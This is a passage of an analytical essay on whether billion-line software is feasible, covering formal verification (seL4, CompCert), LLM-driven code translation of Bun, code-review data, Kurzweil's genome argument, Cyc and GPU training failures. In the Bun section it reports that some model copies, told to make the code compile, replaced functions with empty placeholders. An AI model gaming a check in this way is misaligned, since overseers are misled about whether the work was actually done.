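Google's reliability engineers wrote in a 2016 book that roughly 70 percent of outages come from changes to a live system. This is a rule of thumb from their own experience. Outsiders can't check it, and it doesn't separate out the changes that did harm only by interacting with something else. Outages often involve both a change and an interaction. The AWS outage began without a new release or a mistaken command, but the automatic system was changing DynamoDB's addresses at the time. All four outages involved at least two parts that worked well enough until they interacted under unusual conditions.

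We would expect this kind of failure if coupling makes large systems fragile, so it gives Ray's argument some support. But AWS's published record does not show large outages becoming more frequent, which they should be if complexity were overwhelming the operators. AWS promises a public report whenever an outage has broad and significant effects, and by July 2026 it listed 18 since 2011. Eight were from 2011 to 2015, five from 2016 to 2020, and five from 2021 onwards, although AWS grew enormously over those years. Eleven of the 18 name its eastern US region. One of these, *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts*, describes a DynamoDB failure in September 2015 that also spread to other services.

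AWS decides which outages qualify, so the list is not an independent measure. It also counts a short outage and a fourteen-hour one equally. As more businesses depend on AWS, the same number of outages can do more harm.

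## Proof and machine-written code as ways past the limit

Staged releases and error budgets help operators tolerate the faults in very large software. Engineers can also try to prevent those faults by proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, or by having language models write and check the code, which gives them far more labour than they could hire. Ray's limit applies to what people can design and check by hand, so either method might get past it.

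### What the seL4 proof covers

One of the most thorough proofs of a working program is the one for seL4, a very small operating-system kernel. seL4 does only the jobs that need complete control of the machine, such as dividing up memory and passing messages between programs. Device drivers run outside it. Klein, Andronick and colleagues (2014), in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel*, describe three versions of the kernel, each more detailed than the last:

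1. The abstract specification states what each operation does, but not how. For example, it requires the kernel to choose some task that is ready to run, or to wait if there is none.
2. The executable specification states how the kernel does it. To choose a task, the kernel searches a set of queues in order of priority.
3. The C program does the same work quickly on a real processor, and fixes details such as where the queues sit in memory.

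The researchers proved that the C program can never do anything the abstract specification forbids. They defined when a state of a more detailed version of the kernel matches a state of a less detailed one. They then proved that if two states match and the detailed version takes a step, the less detailed version allows a step that leads to another match. Since the starting states match, every later state of the detailed version has a match too, however long the kernel runs. People worked out the proof, and a program called Isabelle checked it.

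A proof covers every input, including those that Butler and Finelli's testers would not reach even after a million years of testing. But it holds only if its assumptions are true. The team's first proof, finished in 2009, assumed that the compiler translated the C program correctly. The team later removed this assumption by proving that the translated kernel behaves as the C program specifies. It also proved the kernel enforces its rules about which programs may use which memory. By 2014, according to Klein and colleagues, the remaining assumptions concerned some hand-written processor instructions, the code that starts the machine, the management of fast temporary memory, and the hardware. Trustworthy Systems' *A Formally Correct Operating System Kernel* reports that the proofs have since grown to cover more types of processor.

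The designers also made the kernel easier to prove correct. For instance, a device can normally interrupt a kernel at almost any moment, so a proof would have to consider an interruption after every line. seL4 checks for interruptions only at a few chosen points.

### The cost of proving a billion lines

Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, reports that it verified 7,500 of the 2009 kernel's 8,700 lines of C. The proof had 200,000 lines, or about 27 for every verified line. The whole project took about 25 person-years, including design, programming and new research. Lin (2026), in *Paper Notes*, puts the proof work specific to seL4 at about 11 person-years.

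If the proof grew in proportion to the code, a much larger program would need the following:

| | seL4 in 2009 (7,500 verified lines) | A million lines | A billion lines |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of proof | 200,000 | 27 million | 27 billion |
| Person-years to prove | 11 | 1,500 | 1.5 million |
| Person-years to write (COCOMO II, nominal) | 2 | 490 | 970,000 |

By this estimate, proving a billion lines correct would take only about one and a half times as much work as writing them. But the estimate assumes that effort grows in proportion to the program's size, which is optimistic. Klein and colleagues note that the parts of a very small kernel depend heavily on one another, so changing one part can invalidate facts that another part's proof relies on. If effort grew with the square of the program's size, a million lines would take about 200,000 person-years and a billion lines about 200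 billion. Programmers could avoid much of that growth by dividing the program into parts that depend on one another only through narrow interfaces.

Developers also have to update the proof as the program changes. Klein and colleagues had done this for almost a decade by 2014, so a program with a proof can still change. By then the kernel had about 10,000 lines, while the proofs and specifications had grown to 480,000, partly because the team had proved more properties of the kernel.

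Proving only the code that everything else depends on takes less work. A proved kernel can stop a faulty driver from damaging another program's memory, even if the driver itself is unproved. In a system with a billion lines, a 10,000-line kernel would be 0.001 percent of the code. But the kernel can't make the rest of the code correct. The programs that left DynamoDB without an address in 2025 did so by changing records they were allowed to change, so even a perfect kernel would not have stopped them.

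### Proved and unproved compilers

Compilers are a good case for checking whether proof works in practice, because researchers have tested proved and unproved ones with the same tool. *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2011) describes that tool, Csmith, which generates random C programs. A tester can compile each program with several compilers, run the compiled versions and compare their outputs. If the outputs differ, at least one compiler is wrong.

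In three years, Yang and colleagues reported more than 325 previously unknown compiler bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others. This included early versions of CompCert, a compiler whose main stages are proved to preserve a program's meaning, but CompCert's errors were outside those stages. *A Clever Way to Find Compiler Bugs* (2019) quotes them as saying that the kind of bug they found in the middle stages of all the other compilers was absent from CompCert. By early 2011 they could no longer make its development version mistranslate any program, despite spending about six years of processor time trying.

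Csmith generated no programs with text strings, fractional numbers or functions that call themselves, according to *Paper Reading* (2022), a blogger's summary of the paper. But the other compilers failed on the same restricted programs, so the comparison is fair and strongly favours proof.

One of CompCert's early errors arose because its proof, though valid, relied on an incomplete description of PowerPC processors. Some PowerPC instructions have only 16 bits for a certain number. The description left out this limit, so the compiler could produce instructions that no PowerPC could carry out. Processors can also have defects that make them silently miscalculate, even when running a program that has been proved correct.

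Proof removes the faults that programmers introduce when they turn a specification into code, but the specification itself can be wrong. Many of the worst failures began with people who had misunderstood what the system needed to do. Engineers might well have been able to prove that the software of Mars Polar Lander and the Boeing 737 MAX met its specification, and the crashes would still have happened.

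### Rewriting Bun in 11 days

Having machines write code makes the code itself cheaper. One example is Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and gets more than 22 million downloads a month. In May 2026 its creator, Jarred Sumner, used a language model to translate it from Zig to Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that the original had 535,496 lines of Zig, excluding comments, and that the work took 11 days. These figures are self-reported, and Sumner works for Anthropic, which owns Bun and makes the model he used, a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5.

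Bun had recurring crashes and leaks because Zig leaves programmers to release memory at the right time. Rust's compiler rejects many such mistakes. Sumner organised the translation like this:

1. He spent about three hours discussing with the model how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, and had it write a guide. The model also worked out how long each piece of data had to stay in memory.
2. He tried the process on three files, then ran it on all 1,448. At peak, 64 copies of the model worked at once.
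3. One copy translated each file, and two others looked for faults in the result. The reviewers saw the new code but not the first copy's reasoning. A further copy made the corrections.
4. The translated code produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the copies divided up and fixed.
5. They then worked through Bun's existing tests until all of them passed on six kinds of computer. On one of these, the tests made almost 1.4 million separate checks.

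Sumner watched for problems and changed the instructions when he found one. At first the copies overwrote one another's work. Later, when he told them to get the code to compile, some replaced troublesome functions with empty placeholders. He says he didn't delete or skip any tests.

The model's work up to that point would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, or 31 cents a line. The Federal Aviation Administration paid $700 to $900 a line for its air-traffic control software. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew Bun well would have needed about a year to do the same work as the model.

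At the same pace, a billion lines would take 1,867 such runs and cost about $308 million. The runs would take about 56 years one after another, but 56 at a time could finish in about a year. Bun had 19 known regressions, all of which Sumner's team has fixed. At the same rate, a billion lines would have about 35,000.

One of the 19 looks a lot like the drip pump's counter. A copy of the model put in a temporary value of 64 where the original program used a much larger number, and the temporary value stayed in the code. This cut the number of long file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to about 270,000. The tests still passed, but some real projects had more files than that.

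Outside evidence confirms that people use the new version. Willison (2026), an independent programmer, found the number of an unreleased Bun version inside Anthropic's coding tool Claude Code, along with the names of 563 Rust files. Sumner also says the new version fixes 128 bugs from the last Zig version. In one test, 2,000 repeated operations left the old version using 6.7 gigabytes of memory and the new one using 0.6. But some of these improvements came from work after the translation, and people have had only months to find faults in the new version, compared with years for the old one.

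### Why the Bun port was a favourable case

Translating a program takes much less work than creating one. Sumner estimated that translating Bun by hand would take three person-years, while COCOMO II's nominal formula gives about 245 person-years for a new program of the same size. The formula's figure is probably far too high for Bun, whose first version Sumner wrote alone in a year. But a translator, human or machine, avoids the decisions that take up much of a software project, because the original developers have already worked out what each function should do, how the parts fit together and which features users want.

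The old program also served as a specification, and its tests could check the new one because they were written in neither Zig nor Rust. Without those tests, Sumner would have had to find faults by reading the code, and the change added about a million lines. At 200 lines an hour, a careful reader would need almost three years to read them once.

For most new software, nobody has a million ready-made checks. If models wrote the checks too, the program and its checks could contain the same misunderstanding. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus found that programs by different models often shared a mistake, and Sumner's reviewers were copies of the model that wrote the code.

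### Machine-written proofs

A proof can be checked without relying on the judgement of the language model that wrote it. A program like Isabelle accepts only valid steps, whether a mathematician or a model wrote them. The model can fail a thousand times with little harm, as long as one attempt succeeds.

If models could write proofs for 31 cents a line, the cost of translating Bun, the 27 billion lines of proof for a billion-line program would cost about $8 billion, compared with about $220 billion for 1.5 million person-years of human work. Finding a proof is usually harder than translating code, so the cost could be much higher. But a program designed to be easy to prove might need far fewer lines of proof per line of code than seL4 did.

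Somebody would still have to check the specification, and a model that optimizes hard for a bad one could make matters worse. If the specification for a drip pump requires only that it never deliver more than the prescribed dose, a pump that never runs meets it. The copies that replaced Bun's functions with empty placeholders did much the same thing, since an empty function compiles. Sumner noticed because he knew what the functions were supposed to do.

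### More code than finished software

Models already write a lot of code outside such special projects. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier to recognise machine-written functions in the work of about 160,000 programmers. They estimated that models wrote 29 percent of new Python functions in the United States. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026) dates that figure to the end of 2024. Google said in October 2024 that models generated more than a quarter of its new code, and Anthropic's chief executive said in September 2025 that Claude wrote "70, 80, 90 percent" of the company's code.

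Those shares do not measure how much more working software people get. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) uses data on more than 100,000 people to compare programmers who adopted AI tools with similar programmers from a year earlier. Together, tools that complete code as a programmer types, agents that work alongside the programmer and agents that work alone increased the number of recorded changes by 180 percent, but the number of projects by only 50 percent and the number of released versions by 30 percent. Agents that work alongside a programmer increased the number of lines of code by 741 percent but the number of releases by only 20 percent.

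Demirer and colleagues explain the difference by the human work that remains, such as reviewing changes and deciding when a program is ready. They estimate that extra code is a poor substitute for this work, with an *elasticity of substitution* of 0.25. (At zero, extra code could not replace any of it.) To see what this implies, let *C* be the amount of code and *H* the amount of human work, and suppose that both matter equally and start at 1. Output is then

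$$Y=\left(\tfrac{1}{2}C^{-3}+\tfrac{1}{2}H^{-3}\right)^{-1/3}$$

Doubling the code raises output by 21 percent, but an unlimited amount of code raises it by only 26 percent, because people can't do any more of the remaining work than before. This one-stage example is simpler than the researchers' model, which has several stages, but it shows why more code alone might not produce a useful billion-line program.

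The estimate could change quickly. In *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer told Eastwood that people still do some tasks because AI is not good at them, and that better models may take over those tasks. The researchers didn't estimate how agents that work alone affect releases, because such agents cannot release software. They could judge quality only indirectly, from downloads and ratings. The number of new apps rose in most of the four marketplaces they studied, but total use of new apps did not rise in any of them.

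### Who reads the code?

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 802 developers at a software company whose technical director had told them in June 2025 to double their output. Output was measured in pull requests, which are proposed changes that wait for approval. By April 2026 the average had risen from 21 to 44 per active developer each month. In the paper's main estimate, AI increased the number of pull requests by about 46 percent. Its other estimates range from about 14 percent, averaged over the months after a developer adopted AI, to a near-doubling after nine months of use.

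The company's total number of pull requests rose 3.1-fold, while the number of reviewers rose only 1.5-fold. The company relied more on automated review:

| | Before | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Pull requests with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Pull requests that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

These percentages understate the change, because there were also many more pull requests. If the company had 1,000 a month before and 3,100 after, the number with no human review would have risen from 110 to 992, about nine times as many. The number with a written human comment would have risen more slowly, from 390 to about 650.

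Quality did not obviously fall. Developers did not withdraw a larger share of changes than before, and fixes did not follow AI-written changes unusually often. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but they had no data on service failures or on how easy the code was to maintain. Measures that cover only the first two weeks would also have missed a fault like CrowdStrike's, which went unnoticed for five months. Withdrawals might also stay rare if nobody reads the code closely enough to notice its problems.

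Public projects show a similar decline in human attention. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that reviewers' comments per thousand changed lines fell by roughly half after early 2024. Comments also fell on changes without traceable AI use, so AI tools may not be the only reason. *Beyond Code Generation* (2026) cites a survey by Google's DORA research programme, which found that organisations using more AI delivered software faster but less stably. The survey cannot show that AI caused the instability.

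### Does the code get worse with repeated changes?

Very large programs are changed for years, so a small flaw in how people or models correct them can matter more than the quality of the first version. Suppose each correction introduces *r* new faults on average. Removing *F* faults then takes *F*/(1 − *r*) corrections. At Hatton's rate of one faulty correction in seven, a program with 500,000 known faults needs about 583,000 corrections. If every second correction introduces a fault, it needs a million. If every correction introduces at least one, the program never gets better, however little effort each correction takes.

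Coding agents came into wide use only in 2025, so nobody has yet been able to watch them maintain a program for ten years. Shorter studies have had mixed results. He et al. cite research in which AI tools left open-source programs more complex and agents' code needed rewriting more often than people's, but also a controlled experiment in which programmers found code that others had written with AI no harder to extend than code written without it. *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity* (2026) contrasts a study that found no significant change in how often programmers rewrote code with reports from the company GitClear, which found more rewriting and duplication as AI spread. GitClear could not identify which code AI had written, so other changes in programming might explain its result.

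AI seems to help less with older code. At the company He and colleagues studied, it raised output by 44 percent in projects started since 2022 but by only 12 percent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. The newer projects also used more modern technology, which may explain part of the difference. But most of a billion-line system would probably be old code, so the gains from new projects are a poor guide to how much AI would help with such a system.

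### Cheaper code, scarcer understanding

The Bun port supports the view that having machines write code removes the cost limit. Willison quotes the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto as saying that Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two, although choosing a language used to be a lasting commitment. A company might similarly rebuild an old program that nobody wants to change, which is the problem Lanier described. Where good automatic checks exist, the cost of code is probably no longer the main obstacle.

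For new software, the evidence from He and Demirer favours the view that the limit has moved to review and understanding. Models may take over much of the review too, since they already reviewed more of that company's changes than people did, without an obvious loss of quality. But a person still has to know what the software is for, and a mistake about its purpose can pass every automatic check. In the small project described in *Building a research-software catalog with a coding agent* (2026), the worst failures were plausible results that were incomplete or wrong, rather than crashes.

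Ray doubted that people could both "produce and manage" software of a billion lines, and machines have so far helped more with producing code than with managing it. Google manages its two billion lines partly by giving every directory owners who understand it. If the owners stop reading the changes they approve, they will gradually lose that understanding. He and colleagues studied a company whose codebase grew from 4 million to 6.5 million lines while people read a shrinking share of the changes. A billion-line codebase would be about 150 times larger than that.

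## Whether intelligent software needs billions of lines of code

The difficulty of managing a billion lines of code matters to Ray's conclusion only if intelligent software has to be about that long, which he assumes without argument. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil takes Ray to mean that a human brain is as complex as billions of lines of code, though Ray's essay never claims this. Kurzweil argues that that estimate is far too high.

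### Kurzweil's genome argument

Kurzweil's evidence is the size of the human genome. DNA has four chemical letters, so each letter takes two bits. The genome's three billion letters take six billion bits, or 750 million bytes, which Kurzweil rounds up to 800 million. Much of this is repetition. One sequence, called ALU, occurs hundreds of thousands of times, and a compression program can store it just once, with a list of its locations.

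Kurzweil put what remains at 23 million bytes in *One Half an Argument*, his 2001 reply to Lanier on Edge. In 2005 he gave a range of 30 to 100 million bytes and thought that perhaps two-thirds of it described how the brain works. By 2010 he was using 50 million bytes, with 25 million for the brain, which he converted into a million lines of code.

Kurzweil estimated in 2001 that describing the 100 trillion connections in a grown brain would take a million times as much information as the genome contains. His explanation is that the genome specifies processes, not connections. The wiring starts out partly random and organises itself as the person encounters the world. In the cerebellum, for example, a few genes describe a pattern of four cell types that repeats billions of times with random variations.

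The conversion into lines of code favors Kurzweil's argument too much, because it compares compressed DNA with uncompressed program text. If program text shrinks to a fifth of its size, a line of 40 bytes becomes 8 bytes, and 25 million bytes correspond to about three million lines instead of one million. The difference hardly matters here, since both figures are far below a billion. Even the whole genome, including its repeated sequences, is equivalent to only 20 million lines of 40 bytes.

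### What the genome leaves out

After Kurzweil repeated the argument in a talk in August 2010, the biologist P. Z. Myers, in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*, called its premise "utterly false". Myers argued that the genome is the data for a brain rather than the program, and that the program is the development of the organism, in which cells respond to one another and to their surroundings.

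One of Myers's examples is RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that is active in the brain. The letters that encode it would take 138 bytes to store, but nobody can tell from them that RHEB helps control how cells multiply. Biologists had to discover that by altering one protein and measuring the effects on others. Myers added that nobody could yet work out from a protein's sequence how it folds. Google DeepMind's AlphaFold has since predicted the shapes of most proteins well, but a protein's shape does not reveal everything it does in a cell.

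Kurzweil replied that he wanted engineers to study the brain itself and had never proposed deriving one from the genome. He had mentioned the genome only to answer people who thought a system equivalent to the brain would take trillions of lines of code. He still maintained that the genome limits how much information a brain contains before it interacts with its environment.

The neurologist Steven Novella objected, in The NESS's *Kurzweil vs Myer on Brain Complexity* (2010), that no such brain exists, because the visual cortex needs sight to develop and the language areas need exposure to language. He also thought Kurzweil made too much of repetition, because each copy of a module has its own connections to the rest of the brain. Novella accepted that some regions are fairly uniform, such as the primary visual cortex, where a grid of neurons corresponds to the field of view. But he thought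 these were the easiest regions to understand and a poor guide to the ones that handle abstract thought.

In *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, Myers compared the genome to an Intel processor. The number of transistors in a processor does not measure how much information went into the operating systems and games that run on it, which people had to write separately.

The dispute is easier to follow as an inequality. Let *I* be the length of the shortest complete description of something. Then, roughly,

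$$I(\text{brain}) \le I(\text{genome}) + I(\text{cells and chemistry}) + I(\text{experience}) + I(\text{chance events})$$

Kurzweil's limit keeps only the first term on the right, and Myers and Novella are correct that he can't drop the others. But a programmer may not have to write those other terms. A machine that learns can get experience from the world, as a brain does. The chemistry is harder to dismiss, because anyone who wanted to grow a brain from a simulated genome would have to simulate it. Most of it is probably not specific to intelligence, though, since it also builds livers.

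The argument still shows that human intelligence can develop from an inherited description much shorter than a billion lines, given machinery that can use the description and an environment to learn from. So nobody can simply assume that a designer would have to write out an intelligent mind in full. The argument does not establish how long a program for an ordinary computer would have to be, or how hard it would be to find. There are 2^200,000,000 possible descriptions of 25 million bytes, and evolution took billions of years to arrive at one that produces people.

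### Cyc, or common sense by hand

Kurzweil wrote in 2001 that he did not expect anyone to program human intelligence "link by link as in some huge CYC-like expert system". Cyc, which the American AI researcher Douglas Lenat began in 1984, is the most determined attempt to do that. Lenat thought computers lacked common sense and that people should supply it by writing it down in formal logic.

A typical rule in Cyc is that every animal with a backbone has a mother, who is a female animal. A program called an inference engine chains such rules together to reach conclusions that nobody entered. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) gives an example from a search for insider dealing. An organisational chart showed that two people had sat next to each other several years earlier. Cyc had a rule that people who sit next to each other know each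 other, so it flagged a possible connection between them.

That rule works in an office but not on a train. Cyc's builders therefore divided its knowledge into contexts, and rules have to be consistent within each context but not across them. This prevents rules from contradicting each other, but people have to decide which context applies and write rules for each one.

According to the abstract of Lenat's 1995 article *CYC*, about a hundred person-years of work had by then produced roughly 100,000 concepts and a million handwritten rules, and Cyc had inferred millions more. Lenat predicted that once people had entered enough knowledge, Cyc would start to learn by itself, by reading ordinary text and running its own experiments (Yuxi Liu's history of the project, quoted in Tsai's 2025 *Obituary for Cyc*), but this never happened. Liu's *Cyc* puts the total after 40 years at 30 million rules,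 $200 million and 2,000 person-years, and finds no evidence of general intelligence.

This is a critic's verdict, and Cycorp, the company behind Cyc, was so secretive that outsiders could test few of its claims. But more sympathetic observers do not say the project succeeded either. In *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023) and His Quest to Capture the World*, Wolfram (2023) calls it "a magnificent experiment" but says he never managed to use Cyc himself. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023), written shortly before Lenat died, argues that Cyc still had an advantage over language models because a user can inspect every step of its reasoning and see where each piece of knowledge came from. It proposes combining the two.

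Cyc supports Ray's doubt that people could design intelligent software by conventional means, but not his argument that such software would be too complex to work. With tens of millions of rules, Cyc could still answer doctors' questions about which patients had developed an infection after a particular operation. But there was no sign that more rules would make it learn.

A large technology company could afford to have a billion rules written. Liu's totals work out to 15,000 rules per person-year and under $7 per rule, although they include work other than writing rules. At those rates, a billion rules would take about 67,000 person-years and $6.7 billion. But the number of rules had already grown thirtyfold since the mid-1990s without producing the learning that Lenat expected, so there was little reason to pay for another thirtyfold increase.

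### Code and parameters in a trained model

A language model gets its knowledge differently, because it consists mostly of a very large set of numbers, called parameters, rather than code. Programmers write the rest, an ordinary program that converts a text into numbers, combines these with the parameters in a long series of multiplications and additions, and calculates a probability for each word or part of a word that could come next. Training sets the values of the parameters without anyone choosing them.

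A model with a single parameter, *w*, is enough to show how this works. Suppose the program predicts *y* by multiplying *x* by *w*, and the data contain one example in which *x* is 2 and *y* is 6:

1. The program starts with *w* = 1 and predicts 2, which is 4 too low.
2. It calculates how the squared error changes as *w* changes. This slope is 2 × (2 − 6) × 2 = −16, so raising *w* will reduce the error.
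3. It moves *w* by a twentieth of the slope, from 1 to 1.8.
4. It repeats the process. The next values of *w* are 2.28 and 2.57, and they get closer and closer to 3.

The number 3 came from the data and isn't written anywhere in the program. A large language model learns in essentially the same way, except that it adjusts billions of parameters at once to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text. Adding more parameters hardly lengthens the program that does this.

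Some working language models need very little code. In nanoGPT, by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, about 300 lines define the model and about 300 more train it. That is enough to reproduce the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019. This version has 124 million parameters, or about 200,000 for each line of code.

nanoGPT relies on PyTorch, a general framework for training models that has well over a million lines. Counting those lines raises the same problem as counting the drip pump's operating system. But the model doesn't need PyTorch, because Karpathy also wrote a version in about 1,000 lines of C that trains GPT-2 without it. Most of a framework's code makes the arithmetic fast on many kinds of hardware and supports people who build other kinds of model.

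Even a generous count of the code is well below a billion lines. If PyTorch had five million lines, and the operating system, compilers and other tools it depends on had 90 million, the total would be 95 million, nearly all of it general-purpose software.

### Why stored size is misleading

A large model is much bigger in bytes than the software Ray thought people were unlikely to produce. Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters.

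| | Approximate size | Where the content comes from |
|---|---|---|
| nanoGPT's 600 lines | 24 kilobytes | A programmer |
| Human genome without repetition (Kurzweil's estimates) | 23 to 100 megabytes | Evolution |
| A billion lines of code, at 40 bytes each | 40 gigabytes | Programmers |
| A trillion parameters, at 2 bytes each | 2 terabytes | Training on data |
| A mature human brain (Kurzweil's estimate) | Thousands of terabytes | Development and experience |

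Ray was worried about how much people have to specify, write and check, which stored size does not measure. The trillion parameters take up 50 times as much space as the billion lines, but an hour of uncompressed high-definition film also takes up more than ten times as much, and nobody has to design its pixels. A programmer can double a model's parameters by changing one or two numbers in its settings, although training it will then cost a good deal more. Engineers can also store each parameter in half a byte, usually with only a modest loss of quality, which shrinks the model from two terabytes to 500 gigabytes without making its design any simpler.

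The parameters have different values, and together they hold most of what the model has learned, so they are not mere repetition like the memory cells on a chip. The model got that information from its training text, much as a brain gets information from experience. Kimi K2 was trained on about 15.5 trillion words and parts of words, or roughly 60 terabytes at four bytes each. Myers and Novella's point therefore applies to language models too, since nobody could work out from nanoGPT's 600 lines what a model would know after training.

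People still make many decisions about a model. They choose and filter the text, write examples of good answers, judge the model's responses, and run experiments to find settings that work. This work takes large teams and is certainly design, but nobody decides what each parameter should be. The drawback is that nobody can read a trillion parameters the way a programmer reads code, which makes a trained model's failures hard to trace.

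### Ray's alternative

Ray himself suggested that software might become intelligent without a designer. He had already built Tierra, a 1990 system in which programs evolved. A program of 80 instructions copied itself into free areas of memory, and Tierra occasionally changed a bit at random. When the memory filled up, Tierra deleted old programs, and it deleted programs sooner if they made many errors.

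Parasites soon appeared. They were only 45 instructions long and had lost the ability to copy themselves, but could use a neighbouring program's copying code. Some of their hosts then became resistant. Ray also found programs that could copy themselves with just 22 instructions. All of these programs evolved without anyone writing them, and evolution often made programs shorter because short ones take less time to copy. Each instruction took five bits, so the original program had 400 bits and the 22-instruction version had 110.

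To give evolution more room, Ray proposed a digital nature reserve that would use spare processing time on many computers, where programs could evolve without engineers setting them a goal. "Digital naturalists" would search it for useful programs, much as people once found rice, chickens and silk in nature. He hoped an intelligence might eventually emerge there, and expected it to be quite unlike a human one.

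He acknowledged that evolution had produced the human mind in carbon chemistry but might not be capable of anything similar in a computer. The programs that had evolved so far contained "at most several thousand bits of genetic information". If that means 5,000 bits, Kurzweil's lowest figure for the genome is about 37,000 times as large.

Kurzweil didn't expect a huge evolutionary program to produce intelligence either. In his 2001 essay he agreed with Lanier that it would get stuck in a local minimum, a solution that every small change makes worse even though a much better one exists. Evolution is also slow, because testing a random change shows only whether the result is better or worse. In the example with *w*, the slope shows which direction to change it. For a model with a million parameters, testing each one separately would take a million runs, while the standard training method gets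 all million slopes with the computation of a few runs. This is probably a large part of why training has produced far more capable systems than evolutionary programs have.

Evolutionary search has been useful on narrower problems. In 2006 NASA launched three small satellites with an antenna that an evolutionary program had designed. The antenna was shaped like a bent paper clip, a design few engineers would have come up with.

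More recently, researchers have replaced random changes with suggestions from language models. In AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, a person supplies a working program and a second program that scores it. A language model reads some of the best versions so far and proposes changes. The system runs the new versions, keeps those with good scores, and repeats the process.

DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications. Since 1969, the best general method of that kind had needed 49. AlphaEvolve also found a program for assigning work to computers that recovers an average of 0.7 percent of Google's worldwide computing capacity. The method works only on problems like these, where a computer can score each solution.

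AlphaEvolve can evolve programs of several hundred lines. At 40 bytes a line, 500 lines come to 160,000 bits, about 30 times the 5,000 I assumed for Ray's evolved programs. However, text is an inefficient way to store instructions, and a person wrote the starting version.

The Darwin Gödel Machine, also from 2025, applies the same idea to a coding agent, a program that uses a language model to work on software. The agent rewrites its own code, while the language model stays the same. Its reported success rate on a set of real programming problems rose from 20 to 50 percent. So in both systems, most of the ability comes from an already trained model. Ray hoped that evolution would produce intelligence, but so far it has done less toward that than trained models have done to make evolution productive.

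### The last step of Ray's argument

Ray's argument holds only if intelligent software must be enormous and people must design it conventionally. Trained models meet neither condition. One of them translated Bun into Rust, which no handwritten system comes close to being able to do, and this is evidence against the objection that trained models are not intelligent.

Ray's more cautious statement has held up better. He saw no evidence that people could "design and build intelligent software", and even after Cyc there is no example of anyone writing it part by part. He also thought the way forward was a process that finds solutions nobody has specified. Training is such a process, although people set its goal, which Ray wanted to avoid. Because models learn from human writing, they converse much more like people than like the alien intelligence he expected.

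Kurzweil was right that a self-organising system would make billions of handwritten lines unnecessary. But he expected engineers to build such a system by studying hundreds of regions of the brain and copying how they work. The general idea of a neural network came from biology, but the design of language models draws very little on detailed maps of brain regions.

Products built around models still need a lot of conventional code. Claude Code includes Bun, for example. A company that offers a model to millions of people also needs databases, payment systems and programs to spread requests across its computers. A fault in any of these can make the service fail even if the model works correctly. If Ray is right about the limits of conventional design, those limits apply to the conventional code in an intelligent product.

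But most of that code would be much the same for an online shop. A company can often switch to a more capable model without changing most of the surrounding software, so greater intelligence does not require a proportional increase in code. The objection would be more serious if Lenat and Marcus are right that a trustworthy general AI also needs formal knowledge and reasoning, because people might then have to write and check much of that knowledge. Even so, Cyc's 30 million rules, at one line each, would come to only 3 percent of a billion lines.

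## How trained systems fail

A language model needs little handwritten code, but training a large one takes tens of thousands of processors, mostly GPUs, running for weeks or months. Engineers divide the model and the training text among the GPUs, which must exchange results after each step before any of them can start the next. One broken GPU can therefore stop all the others, so the series rule fits a training run very well.

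### Why training runs keep stopping

Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) covers 54 days of training on about 16,000 GPUs. The job stopped 466 times, and 419 of those interruptions were unexpected, or one every 3.1 hours. Meta attributed about 78 percent of the unexpected ones to confirmed or suspected hardware faults. The individual GPUs were not especially unreliable, since one interruption every 3.1 hours across the cluster works out to one per GPU every five or six years. *MCCL* (2026) cites a similar estimate that a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have its first network link failure in less than half an hour if each link lasted five years on average.

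*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) gives newer figures from Meta. A job on about 32,000 GPUs had 2.3 interruptions per 1,000 servers a day. The rate for Llama 3 was about 3.9, assuming the usual eight GPUs per server, so the rate had fallen by roughly 40 percent. Hardware again caused 78 percent of the interruptions. GPU memory was the largest single cause, at 23 percent, and software bugs caused only 7 percent.

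But newer chips are not always more reliable. *Leto* (2026) cites a study in which Nvidia's H100 had 3.2 times as many uncorrectable memory errors per chip as the older A100, possibly because the H100 has more memory. Also, not every interruption requires replacing a part. In 19 large jobs at ByteDance, engineers fixed 22.7 percent of the failures by restarting on the same hardware.

Salpekar and colleagues estimate one failure every 18 minutes for a job running on 100,000 GPUs. The rate they measured on 32,000 GPUs would imply one every 50 minutes at that size, so either the larger cluster was less reliable or the two figures count different things. Restarting such a job took up to ten minutes, which would leave as little as eight minutes of useful work out of every 18, or 44 percent.

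### How often to save

A training run survives these failures because engineers regularly save checkpoints. According to *MoFa* (2025), a checkpoint contains the parameters, the internal state of the training method and the starting values of the random-number generators. After a failure, the run resumes from the latest checkpoint and repeats the work done since then.

Saving too often wastes time, and saving too rarely means repeating more work. Let a save take *C* minutes, let failures come *M* minutes apart on average, and let the team save every *t* minutes. Saving then takes up a share *C*/*t* of the time. A failure destroys half an interval's work on average, so repeated work takes up *t*/(2*M*). The sum of the two is smallest when

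$$t=\sqrt{2CM}$$

If saving takes one minute and failures come every three hours, Young's rule gives a best interval between saves of √(2 × 1 × 180), or about 19 minutes.

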